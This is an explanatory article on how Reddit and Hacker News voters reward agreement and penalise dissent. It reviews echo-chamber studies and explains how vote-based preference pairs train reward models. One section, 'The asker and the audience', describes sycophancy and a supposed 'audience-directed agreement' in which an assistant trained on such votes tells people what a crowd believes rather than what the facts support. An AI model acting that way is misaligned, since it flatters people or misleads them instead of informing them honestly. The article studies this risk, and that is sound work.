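# Ideological agreement and downvoting of dissent in online communities

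## How a vote becomes a score and then a training label

On Reddit, Hacker News and similar discussion sites, readers vote comments up or down, and the votes help decide which comments other readers see first. Many readers upvote comments they agree with and downvote those they disagree with. This habit, called agreement voting, pushes down dissent, meaning any comment that goes against the view of most voters in a community, whatever its tone or quality. AI developers have since used the same votes to train AI systems, treating the higher-voted of two comments as the answer people prefer.

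### Posts, comments and scores

Reddit consists of many thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and readers. Their names begin with r/, as in r/AskCulinary, where people ask cooking questions. A user, called the original poster, starts a thread by submitting a post, such as a question or a link, and other users comment on it. Comments on the post itself are called top-level comments, and comments on other comments are called replies. Replies can receive replies of their own, so a long thread branches like a tree.

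Most of these people are strangers to one another. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, looked for friendships on the site by searching for pairs of users who often reply to each other. They found that more than 99.9 percent of comments were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

Each Reddit comment has an up arrow and a down arrow, and a registered user may click one of them, once. Some subreddits switch off the down arrow. The comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus the one point every comment starts with, so 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes make a score of 9. Introductions such as *What Is Reddit?* often leave out the starting point, which would make the score 8. The displayed score is not always exact. Glenski and Weninger report that Reddit stopped showing separate vote totals in July 2014 and moved to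 a "semi-accurate" points display, while its administrators maintained that the rankings were accurate. If two comments' displayed scores differ by only a point or two, their true scores may be in the opposite order.

Votes also count toward a running total for each user, called karma. Upvotes raise it and downvotes lower it, though the match is only approximate, according to Reddit help pages quoted in Android Authority's *Reddit karma explained*. For years, new users with too little karma could be kept from participating. Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) reports that Reddit now wants to rely less on karma and account age and more on built-in anti-abuse systems, because the old requirements kept out too many genuine newcomers.

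Scores matter to readers mainly through sorting. Reddit ranks top-level comments against one another, and replies against other replies to the same comment. At the time of Glenski and Weninger's study, the site showed only the first 200 comments by default, in threads that could run to thousands, so many comments went unread.

The simplest order, "top", puts the highest score first. *New best comment sorting system*, a notice on the forum Less Wrong, points out the flaw in it: early comments have more time to collect votes, and late ones struggle to catch up. In 2009 Reddit introduced another order, "best", to deal with this. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) reproduces the explanation that Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind *xkcd*, wrote for Reddit, along with the mathematics. The method treats the votes so far as a sample and estimates, with 95 percent confidence, the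 lowest share of upvotes the comment would get if everyone voted. With n votes, of which a share p are upvotes, that lower bound is

(p + z²/2n − z√[(p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n]) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is about 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. Munroe's own examples are the comments with 10, 40 and 1 upvotes in the table below. The comments with 5 and 600 upvotes are added to show what happens to a comment that divides its readers.

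| Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Share of upvotes | Lower bound ("best") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 600 | 400 | 201 | 60% | 0.57 |
| 40 | 20 | 21 | 67% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0.27 |

Under "top", the comment with 600 upvotes leads by a wide margin, but under "best" it falls below a comment with five upvotes and no downvotes. The formula fixes a real fault by letting good late comments climb quickly. However, it ranks divisive comments lower than the plain score does, because the bound always stays below the share of voters who approve, however many people vote. That share is a fair estimate of quality if readers vote on quality, but if they vote on agreement, it measures how common the comment's view is among whoever happened to be reading.

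Pew Research Center calls a comment "downvoted" if it has more downvotes than upvotes, and notes that such a comment may not be visible, depending on the reader's settings. Reddit collapses low-scored comments, so a reader has to click to see the text.

The best recent evidence on how much position matters concerns posts. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, Reddit's site-wide feed of trending posts, every two minutes for about eleven months in 2022 and 2023, and analysed 10,000 of the posts. Posts that moved up the feed went on to receive more comments than similar posts that had not, and activity dropped sharply below rank 80. Chan and colleagues matched similar posts statistically and did not move any themselves, so some hidden difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. Comments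 inside a thread may also behave differently, but readers who rarely reach the eightieth post probably rarely reach the eightieth comment either.

### What a vote is supposed to mean

Reddit users wrote an informal etiquette guide, the "reddiquette", which the company hosts. Under it, readers should upvote what contributes to the conversation and downvote what is off topic or adds nothing to the subreddit. They should not downvote an otherwise acceptable contribution just because they personally dislike it. By this standard, a well-argued comment should score fairly well even if most of the community thinks it is wrong.

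Nothing on the site enforces the standard. A reader clicks an arrow without giving a reason. There is also no penalty for downvoting, whereas on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, voters lose some of their own reputation points when they downvote. Reddit's formal content policy gives votes a broader role than the etiquette does. It describes each community's culture as the product of the rules that moderators enforce and, "implicitly", of upvotes, downvotes and discussion, and that culture surely includes some of the community's opinions.

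Hacker News, a technology forum owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator, took the opposite position early on. Its founder, Paul Graham, who posts there as pg, told users that voting by agreement was acceptable, and in about 2009 wrote that "Downvotes have always been used to express disagreement." He then specified that a negative score expresses disagreement, since users seem to leave a comment alone once its score has fallen far enough. If that is right, the final score of an unpopular comment understates how many readers would have voted against it. Another user in the same thread objected that fewer people will voice unpopular opinions if they get punished for them.

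On Hacker News, the text of a downvoted comment fades, and only users above a certain karma threshold can downvote, according to the site's FAQ. For a time the site also killed heavily downvoted comments, which removed them from the default view. Altman (2014), in *An Update on Hacker News*, reported that the site had reversed this after users complained that it penalised unpopular opinions. Some readers now upvote a faded comment when they think it did not deserve the downvotes, whether or not they agree with it.

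A downvote therefore has different official meanings on Reddit and Hacker News. Someone who knows only Reddit's etiquette would read a low score as a sign of a poor or irrelevant comment, while someone who knows Hacker News would suspect that the comment was merely unwelcome. Readers can't tell from the score alone which interpretation is right, and any dataset built from scores has the same ambiguity.

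### From a thread to an assistant

Suppose the regulars of a subreddit for cast-iron pan owners believe that soap ruins a pan. A newcomer asks how to get burnt rice off one. The first commenter answers that a little washing-up liquid is fine, because mild detergent does not dissolve the layer of baked-on oil that protects the iron. An hour later, a second commenter writes that no serious owner lets soap near a pan, and recommends coarse salt and a cloth. The regulars vote, and after a week the soap answer has a score of 12 and the salt answer has 140.

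A developer can turn this thread into a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labeled as preferred. The newcomer's question becomes the prompt, the two comments become the answers, and the salt answer gets the label. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs derived from Reddit votes in this way. Its makers used only pairs in which the higher-scored comment was posted no earlier than the other. They intended the labels to reflect which answer is more helpful, and offered the dataset for training reward models.

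A reward model is a model that learns from preference pairs to score answers. It is usually a language model that its developers have altered to put out a single number in place of text. During training it scores both answers in a pair, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, converts the gap between the two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

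Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, not the Reddit scores used to create the label. If the model initially gives the salt answer 0.5 and the soap answer 1.0, the formula gives salt a 38 percent chance of being the favourite. The label shows that salt won, so training adjusts the model's internal parameters to raise salt's score relative to soap's. If the scores reach 2.0 for salt and 0.5 for soap, the probability is 82 percent. One pair changes the model very little, but over hundreds of thousands of pairs it learns whatever features tend to separate winners from losers. These may include clear explanations, a confident tone or the opinions that voters like to see.

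Developers train the assistant last. It answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the assistant's earlier behaviour, since otherwise it can start to produce strange text that happens to score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the labelled pairs, so it depends just as much on the labels.

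Much of the information about the votes is lost by this stage. A score of 140 against 12 produces the same label as 13 against 12, unless the developer records the margin. The pair doesn't show who voted, and nobody recorded their reasons in the first place.

### The asker and the audience

The newcomer in the example wants a clean pan. The two people who answer probably want to help, though they may also want karma or the respect of the regulars. The readers who vote don't have burnt rice to clean up. They can reward the most useful answer, but they can just as easily reward the one they would have given themselves.

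The score of 140 includes at most one vote from the newcomer, and it doesn't show whether the newcomer voted or which way. On Hacker News, the person receiving a reply has even less say, because users who can downvote other comments cannot downvote direct replies to their own. In an ordinary thread, the score records only the audience's approval, but the subreddit r/ChangeMyView also records the verdict of the person being argued with, who can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view.

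Stanford's documentation describes SHP's labels as "collective" preferences and contrasts them with the "individual" preferences in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For HH-RLHF, people talked with a language model and chose the better of two responses, so the person who asked was also the judge. SHP's labels come from the votes of a crowd that may not include the asker.

A crowd of readers is often a better judge of an answer than the person who asked the question. Someone who asks r/askscience why the sky is dark at night is poorly placed to tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one, while a few hundred readers who know some physics may do it easily. That is a good reason to collect votes, but it is weaker where the audience shares a mistaken or contested belief, as the cast-iron regulars do, because their votes then reward the belief along with the comment's merits.

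These two kinds of judge suggest two ways an assistant can go wrong. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user when the facts or the situation call for correction. Audience-directed agreement is fitting answers to what a group of readers believes, whether or not the user believes it. If two users ask about soap, one sure that it is harmless and the other sure that it ruins pans, a sycophantic assistant agrees with each of them, while one that has absorbed the cast-iron subreddit's votes warns both against soap, contradicting the first user. A test that checks only whether the assistant gives way to the user's stated opinion would miss the second problem.

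Preferences taken from votes would teach real AI assistants to tell audiences what they already believe only if several conditions held. Voters would have to downvote dissent itself, not just faults in how dissenters write. The resulting bias would have to remain after threads and pairs were selected. A reward model would have to learn it as something more general than one community's views on soap, and the assistant would have to show it in conversations with people who never read the subreddit.

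## Who meets whom: echo-chamber studies of Reddit

People on Reddit can only downvote dissent they see, and they would see little of it if they met only others who shared their views. Some echo-chamber studies of Reddit find that political opponents reply to each other more often than chance would predict, while others find that people keep to their own side. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured.

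### What researchers measure

The echo chamber metaphor is older, but its political use took off with Cass Sunstein's *Republic.com* (2001). *Where do cross-cutting discussions happen?* credits Sunstein with the idea that people are confined to settings where they hear their own views back. Researchers have not agreed on one formal definition. According to *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers*, a review of 28 studies by Mahmoudi and colleagues found three elements in use: a group of like-minded people, more contact inside the group than outside it, and beliefs that grow firmer as a result. Bruns's definition, which *Echo chamber detection and analysis* adopts, is stricter and requires that members connect with each other "to the exclusion of outsiders". For the question of voting, it is enough to define an echo chamber as a setting in which people mostly meet views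 like their own and are cut off from others.

Reddit's public data doesn't show who reads what, so researchers look at whom people reply to, which communities they comment in, and which news sites they link to. These measures can give different results for the same person. Someone who links only to their own party's favourite newspapers but spends an hour a day arguing with the other side in r/politics would appear to be in an echo chamber based on their links, but not based on their replies.

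### Replies between Trump and Clinton supporters

The most detailed evidence on replies comes from *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021). The paper covers r/politics, the largest political subreddit, during 2016, a US presidential election year.

The researchers labelled users as Trump or Clinton supporters based on where else they posted. The rules of r/The_Donald restricted it to "Trump Supporters Only", while r/hillaryclinton and r/HillaryForAmerica existed to support Hillary Clinton's campaign. Users who posted on only one side were given that side's label. Another 3,702 had posted on both, and the researchers assigned them to the side where their comments had the higher average score, discarding ties. Of the labelled users, 31,218 were active in r/politics that year, including 27,012 Trump supporters and 4,206 Clinton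 supporters. These users responded to one another 716,765 times.

De Francisci Morales and colleagues first divided all these replies by who wrote them and who received them. Trump supporters replying to each other accounted for 40 percent, and Clinton supporters replying to each other for 10 percent. The other half were between the two camps, with 25 percent going in each direction. Clinton supporters therefore wrote 35 percent of all replies and sent 72 percent of theirs, calculated from the unrounded figures, to Trump supporters. Trump supporters wrote 65 percent of all replies and sent 38 percent of theirs to Clinton supporters.

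Whether 72 percent is a lot depends on what chance would produce. Trump supporters were 87 percent of the users, so going by headcount, Clinton supporters seem to have avoided them. However, some people attract far more replies than others, and Clinton supporters were much more active than their numbers suggest. The researchers therefore compared the real network with a randomly rewired one, in which every user sends and receives as many replies as before but the pairings are shuffled. In that network,

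P(a reply goes from camp X to camp Y) = (share of replies X writes) × (share of replies Y receives)

Since the writer's camp doesn't affect who gets the reply, about 66 percent of anyone's replies should go to Trump supporters and 34 percent to Clinton supporters.

| Replies written by | Replies received by | Observed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters | Trump supporters | 72% | 66% |
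| Clinton supporters | Clinton supporters | 28% | 34% |
| Trump supporters | Clinton supporters | 38% | 34% |
| Trump supporters | Trump supporters | 62% | 66% |

Both camps replied to opponents more often than expected by chance, Clinton supporters especially. The preference was modest, with half of all replies crossing camps against an expected 45 percent. In a regression, the odds of one user replying to another were about 20 percent higher if they supported different candidates, and adjusting for how well each user's comments usually scored barely changed this. Conover and colleagues had found the opposite on Twitter in 2010, where users mentioned and especially retweeted their own side more often than expected by chance.

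On an automated sentiment scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), Clinton supporters' replies averaged 0.058 to each other and 0.011 to Trump supporters. Both averages are close to neutral, but the difference is consistent with many of the exchanges between the two groups being arguments.

An, Kwak and colleagues (2019), in *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces*, had already studied r/politics with a stricter rule for who counts as a supporter. A user needed at least ten comments in r/hillaryclinton or r/The_Donald, with an average score there of zero or more. Calculated from their reply counts, 70 percent of Clinton supporters' replies to either camp went to Trump supporters, and 38 percent of Trump supporters' replies went to Clinton supporters. The close match suggests that the result doesn't depend on the labelling rule, though it is hardly an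 independent replication, since both teams used the same year of the same subreddit. An and colleagues also shuffled which users wrote which comments 1,000 times, and again found more replies across camps than chance would produce, in both r/politics and r/news.

They also found a good deal of separation. Supporters of at least one candidate commented on 172,989 posts in r/politics, but supporters of both commented on only 38 percent of these. In r/news the share was 16 percent. Some of this separation is unavoidable, because a post with only one comment from a labelled user can't include both camps. Still, although the camps interacted heavily, many threads had comments from only one of them.

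Counting replies also gives the most weight to the people who write the most. *Exploring YouTube's Political Communication Networks during the 2024 French Elections* (2025) reports that most users stayed within their own camp, and that those who commented across political lines wrote far more than average. If r/politics worked the same way, its typical commenter argued with the other side less than the reply totals suggest.

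### How r/politics scored the two camps

De Francisci Morales and colleagues also averaged the scores of each user's comments in r/politics. Clinton supporters' comments scored much higher on average, while Trump supporters' scores covered a wider range. The researchers plot these results but don't give the averages, so it is hard to say how large the gap was.

The gap is striking because Trump supporters outnumbered Clinton supporters in the sample by more than six to one, and would have won easily if only these users had voted, each for their own camp. But the sample was a small part of the audience. An and colleagues counted 467,208 people who commented in r/politics in 2016, about fifteen times the number in the sample, and people who never comment can vote too. De Francisci Morales and colleagues concluded that general opinion in the subreddit had a liberal bias, which did not seem to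 discourage Trump supporters from commenting in large numbers.

Agreement voting would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how the two camps wrote. The comparison is between authors and does not match their comments on quality, topic or tone. Trump supporters may have been ruder on average, or more of them may have come to provoke.

An and colleagues' labelling data make rudeness a less convincing explanation. Among active commenters in r/hillaryclinton, 321 had a negative average score there, and 103 of them had also commented in r/The_Donald. Those 103 averaged about 7.5 in r/The_Donald, compared with 2.0 for all comments in that subreddit. Similarly, 430 active commenters had negative averages in r/The_Donald, and the 16 who also commented in r/hillaryclinton averaged 2.7 there. Someone who is just unpleasant or dull should do badly with both audiences. However, these users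 didn't post the same comments in both places, and they may have behaved better where others shared their views.

An and colleagues took the negative scores to mean that the community had rejected these people, and removed them from the list of supporters. De Francisci Morales and colleagues made a similar assumption when they used scores to decide which side a user was on. Both decisions are sensible if voters reward agreement, and they affected only a small share of users. But because scores helped define the camps, these users can't provide independent evidence of how voters treat each camp.

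### Which communities people join

Reddit looks much more divided when measured by where people comment. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, analysed 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018 in about 10,000 subreddits. They trained a model to place subreddits with similar commenters close together in a space, without using the text of the comments. They then averaged the direction from r/democrats to r/Conservative with the directions between nine similar pairs to get a left–right axis. Subreddits that state a partisan affiliation in their descriptions landed on the expected side.

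Only 8 percent of political discussion on Reddit took place in the most left-wing communities, but people who commented in those communities made 44 percent of their political comments there. If people ignored politics when choosing where to talk, the two percentages would be the same. For the most right-wing communities, the figures were 16 percent and 62 percent.

These numbers are compatible with frequent exchanges between left and right in r/politics. The left-wing commenters still made more than half of their political comments outside left-wing communities, and some of those presumably led to arguments with conservatives. Efstratiou, Blackburn and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Polar Opposites*, similarly found from 421 million comments in 918 political subreddits that users commented mostly in a home group of related subreddits but also a fair amount elsewhere. Efstratiou and colleagues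 therefore treat an echo chamber as a matter of degree, measured by the share of a user's comments made in the home group. Their method also grouped r/politics with r/Liberal and r/obama because the same people commented in all three, which is consistent with r/politics having a left-leaning audience.

A community's politics can change because its membership changes, even if individual members keep their views. Waller and Anderson found that far-left and far-right communities accounted for 2.8 percent of political activity in January 2015 and 24.8 percent in November 2016. New and newly political users drove a disproportionate part of the shift, which came entirely from the right, while individuals rarely moved far toward the extremes. A comment that would have scored well in a subreddit one year could therefore score badly the next because different people were voting.

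### Which news people share

In *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020) held that an echo chamber requires both opinions that split into opposing camps and a preference for contact with one's own camp. They estimated each Reddit user's politics from the news outlets the user linked to, a method that allows comparison with other sites. Each user's score was the average of those outlets' leanings, from −1 for extreme left to +1 for extreme right. They then compared this score with the average score of the people the user replied to.

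Cinelli and colleagues concluded that Facebook and Twitter had clear echo chambers and that Reddit and Gab, a site popular with the far right, did not. On Facebook and Twitter, users fell into two separate groups, each surrounded by users with similar leanings. Reddit and Gab each had a single group, which leaned left on Reddit and right on Gab. Even the Reddit users with more extreme news habits tended to interact with the majority.

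The Gab result shows the limits of this test, which looks for separation between opposing camps. The Gab data included almost no left-wing users, so there was no opposing camp to find. Most people would still call Gab an echo chamber, and a left-wing comment there would face hostile votes. The Reddit result has a milder version of the same problem, because a single left-leaning group with no clear split can outvote its dissenters.

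The data also have weaknesses. Cinelli and colleagues could estimate the politics of only 15 percent of users in r/politics and 20 percent in r/news, because most people never linked to a rated outlet. They also built the Twitter network from follows and the Reddit network from replies. People tend to follow accounts they like but often reply to object, so part of the contrast between the two sites may come from this difference in method. That explanation works less well for Facebook, where they connected users who had commented on the same post and still found two camps.

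*Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of news on Reddit. Mok, Inzlicht and Anderson found that a small minority of users did most of the polarised news sharing, a pattern they call "echo tunnels" in their title. Monti and colleagues found that demographics divided people in news discussions more than ideology did.

In their own study, by contrast, Rizoiu and colleagues describe echo chambers as "quantifiably dominant" in r/Brexit. They studied 871,955 posts and comments from November 2015 to February 2021, using a language model trained on about 5,000 hand-labelled examples to classify each as for Brexit, against it or neither. Nearly 40 percent of interactions were between like-minded users, and exchanges between opponents were rare.

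This evidence is newer than the r/politics studies but doesn't overturn them, because it concerns a different community, the model made many mistakes, and the main results include no comparison with chance. That comparison matters a lot in a one-sided subreddit, where most exchanges would be between like-minded users even if nobody avoided opponents. Among the hand-labelled texts, those against Brexit outnumbered those in favour by about four to one. If users with an opinion split the same way and replied to each other at random, like-minded pairs would make up 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of their exchanges.

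### After a reply from the other side

In *Integrated or Segregated?*, Xia, Monti and colleagues (2024) tested whether contact with opponents has any effect on people, and whether it drives them back to their own side. They used comments in r/news from August and September of each year from 2014 to 2018. They took the first reply each user received and compared the user's activity in partisan subreddits during the 30 days before and after it.

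Users whose top-level comments drew a reply from the other party were not significantly more likely to increase their activity in that party's subreddits. When the user's comment was itself a reply to someone else, a response from the other party went with about 19 percent higher odds of an increase than no response, and a response from the user's own party went with 30 percent higher odds. The most likely explanation is that a reply from either party encourages people to comment more. Xia and colleagues also found no strong sign of a backfire effect, since replies from opponents didn't push people toward their own party's subreddits any more than replies from their own side did. Tone may matter, since *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (2025) cites a study of Reddit by Marchal in which negative exchanges across party lines increased polarisation and positive ones reduced it.

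Xia and colleagues counted a comment as activity only if its score was zero or higher, to exclude trolling. This means that a conservative who argued politely in a liberal subreddit but was voted below zero would not be counted as having gone there.

### Hearing dissent and voting it down

A comment's score combines the votes of everyone who clicked an arrow, but a reply network records only individual decisions to respond. Suppose a Trump supporter comments in r/politics and 15 Clinton supporters reply to object, while 20 readers upvote the comment and 60 downvote it. The thread adds 15 exchanges between opposing camps to the network, and each further objection makes the subreddit look more open. The network doesn't show the votes or whether Reddit collapsed the comment.

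A community can therefore hear dissent often and still vote it down, and the r/politics results suggest that this happened there. Frequent contact between opponents is no evidence that voters judge both sides' comments by the same standard. Such contact may give voters more opportunities to punish the other side. Rizoiu and colleagues also cite evidence that users who seek out opposing views get fewer upvotes in their own communities. The two camps' averages aren't enough to determine how much of the gap came from the opinions and how much from the way people expressed them. Separating the two requires scores for individual comments, along with measures of the view each one expresses and how well its author argues for it.

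## How dissenting comments are scored

If readers vote by agreement, a dissenting comment should score lower than an equally good comment that most readers agree with. The gap depends on how unevenly readers' opinions are split and how readily they downvote. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these two factors combine.

### A model of agreement voting

Suppose N readers see a comment and a share a of them agree with it. Those who agree upvote it with probability u, and those who disagree downvote it with probability d. Quality adds q, the net upvotes per reader that the comment would earn whatever view it took. Then

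Expected score = 1 + N[a·u − (1 − a)·d + q]

where the 1 is the point every comment starts with.

In a hypothetical thread with 200 readers, 70 percent hold the majority view. One commenter defends that view and another attacks it equally well, so q is 0.02 for both. Ten percent of the readers who agree with a comment upvote it, and 10 percent of those who disagree downvote it, so u and d are both 0.10. Each comment starts at 1 point. The majority comment gets 14 upvotes for agreement, 6 downvotes for disagreement and 4 net upvotes for quality, and ends at 13. The dissenting comment gets 6 upvotes, 14 downvotes and the same 4 for quality, and ends at −3. To match the majority comment's score, it would need a q of 0.10, five times the majority comment's q.

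| Chance that a reader who disagrees downvotes | Majority comment | Dissenting comment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | −3 | 16 |
| 2% | 17.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| 0% | 19 | 11 | 8 |

Suppose 140 readers hold the majority view and 60 disagree, and all of them upvote comments they agree with and downvote the rest. A comment expressing the majority view scores 80, and a dissenting comment scores -80. If nobody downvoted, the scores would be 140 and 60, so half of the gap would remain. A dissenting comment can therefore score poorly without meeting any hostility, and a low average score alone isn't evidence that people downvoted dissent.

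The gap also grows with the audience. With 400 readers and the original 10 percent, the majority comment ends at 25 and the dissenting one at −7. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives −5 as Reddit's threshold for collapsing a comment, so the dissenting one would be collapsed.

Most real comments get less attention than this. According to *Talking to the crowd* (2015), slightly more than half of Reddit comments had exactly one point, and only 5 percent had less. Any penalty for dissent will therefore show mainly in the minority of comments that draw votes. The model also treats votes as independent, so it ignores herding, in which earlier votes influence later ones. Glenski and Weninger note that people often take a comment's visible score to reflect the prevailing opinion.

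The model may also overestimate the scores of dissenting comments because it assumes that people on both sides are equally likely to upvote a comment they agree with. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) asked 58 active members of political subreddits for their views on issues such as abortion rights and military spending, and how likely they were to upvote someone else's comment expressing each view. People said they would probably upvote 83.0 percent of the views they thought most of the subreddit shared, but 65.4 percent of those they thought were in the minority. If u fell in the same proportion for the dissenting comment in the 200-reader thread, its score would drop from −3 to about −4.

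That change is small, and the evidence for it is weak. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, Zhao and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for factors such as how strongly people held the view (p = 0.07).

### Posts labelled by the view they take

The most direct way to look for a penalty for dissent is to label what each contribution argues and compare scores. Oswald and Bright (2021), in *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?*, did this for posts in r/climateskeptics, a subreddit for people who doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. Nearly all of its roughly 50,000 posts were links to other sites.

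One researcher read 3,000 randomly chosen posts and marked each as supporting or opposing the community's view. The other labelled 100 of them separately, and the two agreed on 86 percent. About 9 percent of the posts opposed the community. Reading the posts mattered because the source of a link was a poor guide to the poster's intention. *The Guardian*, a newspaper that treats climate change as a serious threat, appeared 40 times in the sample, mostly in posts that used its articles to support the sceptics or mock the other side. Oswald and Bright then estimated the stance of the remaining posts, chiefly from how the hand-labelled posts had used the same sites.

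Posts that opposed the community scored about 70 percent lower than posts that supported it, in both the hand-labelled sample and the full set. The comparison adjusted for the year, weekday and hour of posting, whether the post was text or a link, and whether it was later deleted.

The same opposing posts drew twice as many comments in the hand-labelled sample and 77 percent more in the full set. The commenters were also more experienced, with about 40 percent more previous contributions to the subreddit. As in r/politics, people read and argued with opposing views but still gave them lower scores.

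This is strong evidence that members penalise posts like these, but it is less clear that they penalise the opinion alone. Oswald and Bright did not measure the quality of posts, and their opposing category included attacks on climate sceptics as well as defences of climate science. Members could also reasonably consider a post defending the consensus off topic in a subreddit devoted to criticising it, and Reddit's etiquette allows downvotes for that. The gap may also differ in size for comments, because a comment competes with others in the same thread while a post competes for a place in the feed.

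The rules of the subreddit r/unpopularopinion encourage people to vote differently from the rest of Reddit so that unpopular views can rise. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) reports that the top posts still tend to express popular opinions. One reason is that many people use the phone app or the redesigned site, which don't show the reminder of the voting rule. Others probably vote as they do everywhere else.

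### People who also argue elsewhere

The most detailed evidence on comment scores compares users rather than the opinions they express. In *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, Efstratiou (2024) asked whether members of partisan communities earn fewer upvotes there if they also take part in r/ChangeMyView, where people invite arguments against their own opinions.

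The data cover four political subreddits from July 2016 to December 2019. Efstratiou defined each user's "home" as the one of the four where they had written most of their comments and had an overall score above 1. About 43,000 users counted as participants because they had posted or commented in r/ChangeMyView at least once. Efstratiou matched each participant with a non-participant from the same home who had started commenting at about the same time, wrote about as much, commented in a similar number of political subreddits and made a similar share of their comments at home.

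| Home subreddit | Leaning | Average score, participants | Average score, non-participants | Difference | Gap in news leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | Far right | 6.54 | 7.54 | 14.20% | 0.35 |
| r/Conservative | Moderate right | 9.38 | 9.62 | 2.53% | 0.26 |
| r/SandersForPresident | Moderate left | 8.42 | 10.21 | 19.22% | 0.05 |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | Far left | 12.25 | 13.29 | 8.14% | 0.05 |

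Participants scored lower on average than non-participants in all four communities, by 2.53 to 19.22 percent. Efstratiou calculates these percentages by dividing each difference by the midpoint of the two groups' averages. As a percentage of the non-participants' average, which is how most people would read "fewer upvotes", the differences are 2.5 to 17.5 percent.

The result is least certain in r/Conservative. The difference was not significant in a simple comparison of averages and narrowly missed significance in a comparison of ranks, but it was significant in two other tests.

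The differences are also very small compared with the variation between individuals. By rank, the largest was in r/ChapoTrapHouse, where a randomly chosen non-participant had a higher average score than a randomly chosen participant about 54 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The groups differed most at the top, where non-participants wrote the highest-scoring comments. Efstratiou argues that this could still matter a good deal, because more people see comments with many upvotes, which then collect more.

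Participants' average scores were all well above the starting point. Efstratiou stresses that their communities gave them somewhat smaller rewards rather than punishing them. The bottom row of the first table shows how that can happen without any downvotes.

This does not establish that the participants were dissenting, because Efstratiou compared people and did not label the stance of their comments. For example, a Sanders supporter who argued about films once on r/ChangeMyView counts as a participant, even if they agree with r/SandersForPresident on everything.

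Efstratiou checked whether participants were less partisan, using the news sites they linked to. Each site had a rating from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right), and in every community the participants' links were less one-sided. The size of this gap, shown in the last column of the table, doesn't match the differences in scores. In r/SandersForPresident, participants linked to almost the same mix of news as everyone else but had the largest shortfall in upvotes, while in r/Conservative they linked to a clearly different mix but had nearly the same scores as everyone else. News links may be a poor measure of differences on the left, since most of the biggest outlets have left-leaning ratings. Still, if dissent were the main cause of the lower scores, one would expect a closer match.

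On the other hand, the rule for assigning homes probably hides some of the penalty. The study assigned no home to anyone whose overall score in their community was 1 or less, so it leaves out the people voters treated worst. If more of them were participants, the true gap is larger.

#### How the participants wrote

Efstratiou also used automated tools to compare the two groups' language. Participants' longer comments needed a slightly higher reading level. Non-participants were significantly more hostile in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered severe toxicity, insults and profanity in four communities. The one clear reversal was in r/ChapoTrapHouse, where swearing was normal and participants swore more, often without malice.

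Participants also sounded less confident and, by most measures, more personal. They used formal, logical language less, although Efstratiou had expected them to use it more because of their practice in debate. Their topics were more explicitly political and less abstract. Nearly all of these differences were small, and Efstratiou did not test whether they explain the gap in scores. A hesitant comment may get fewer upvotes than a confident one making the same point.

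#### Whether downvotes drove people away

Finally, Efstratiou tested whether downvotes push people out of r/ChangeMyView and back to friendlier subreddits, using 10.1 million comments written in 2018 by about 77,000 r/ChangeMyView commenters. Efstratiou recorded whether each comment was in r/ChangeMyView, one of the user's three most-used subreddits or somewhere else, and whether readers had voted it up, down or neither. Efstratiou then used a Markov chain, a model that predicts the next step from the last few, to estimate where each person would comment next.

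After three comments in the same kind of community, people had a 91 to 98 percent chance of staying there, however those comments had been voted on. In r/ChangeMyView, staying was very slightly more likely after three downvoted comments than after three upvoted ones. An early downvote didn't seem to discourage people either, since those who commented only once were less likely to have had that comment downvoted than those who went on to write more.

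However, the method is not well suited to detecting discouragement. It looks at where people comment next, so it doesn't count cases where someone stops commenting altogether after a downvote. A comment's recorded score can also include votes cast after its author wrote their next comment.

Efstratiou's comparison over a longer period points the other way, though Efstratiou calls the result inconclusive. Among people who made at least ten comments in r/ChangeMyView in the first half of 2018, those who had left by the last three months of the year had 15 percent of their comments downvoted, compared with 11 percent for those who stayed. Most people in both groups had no downvoted comments, so the difference comes from a minority who had many.

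### What the most popular comments look like

In *Upvoting Extremism*, Gaudette et al. (2020) studied r/The_Donald to examine how people on the extreme right use Reddit. According to Efstratiou's summary, the subreddit's 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 contained substantially more extreme and hateful speech than comments with fewer upvotes.

This supports the idea that voters reward forceful statements of the shared view, but it provides little information about dissent, because the subreddit's rules prohibited it. The study therefore compares more and less extreme comments from the same side. VOX-Pol's *Upvoting Extremism* (2018), an earlier conference presentation by three of the same researchers, attributed the absence of opposing views to the ban on anti-Trump content.

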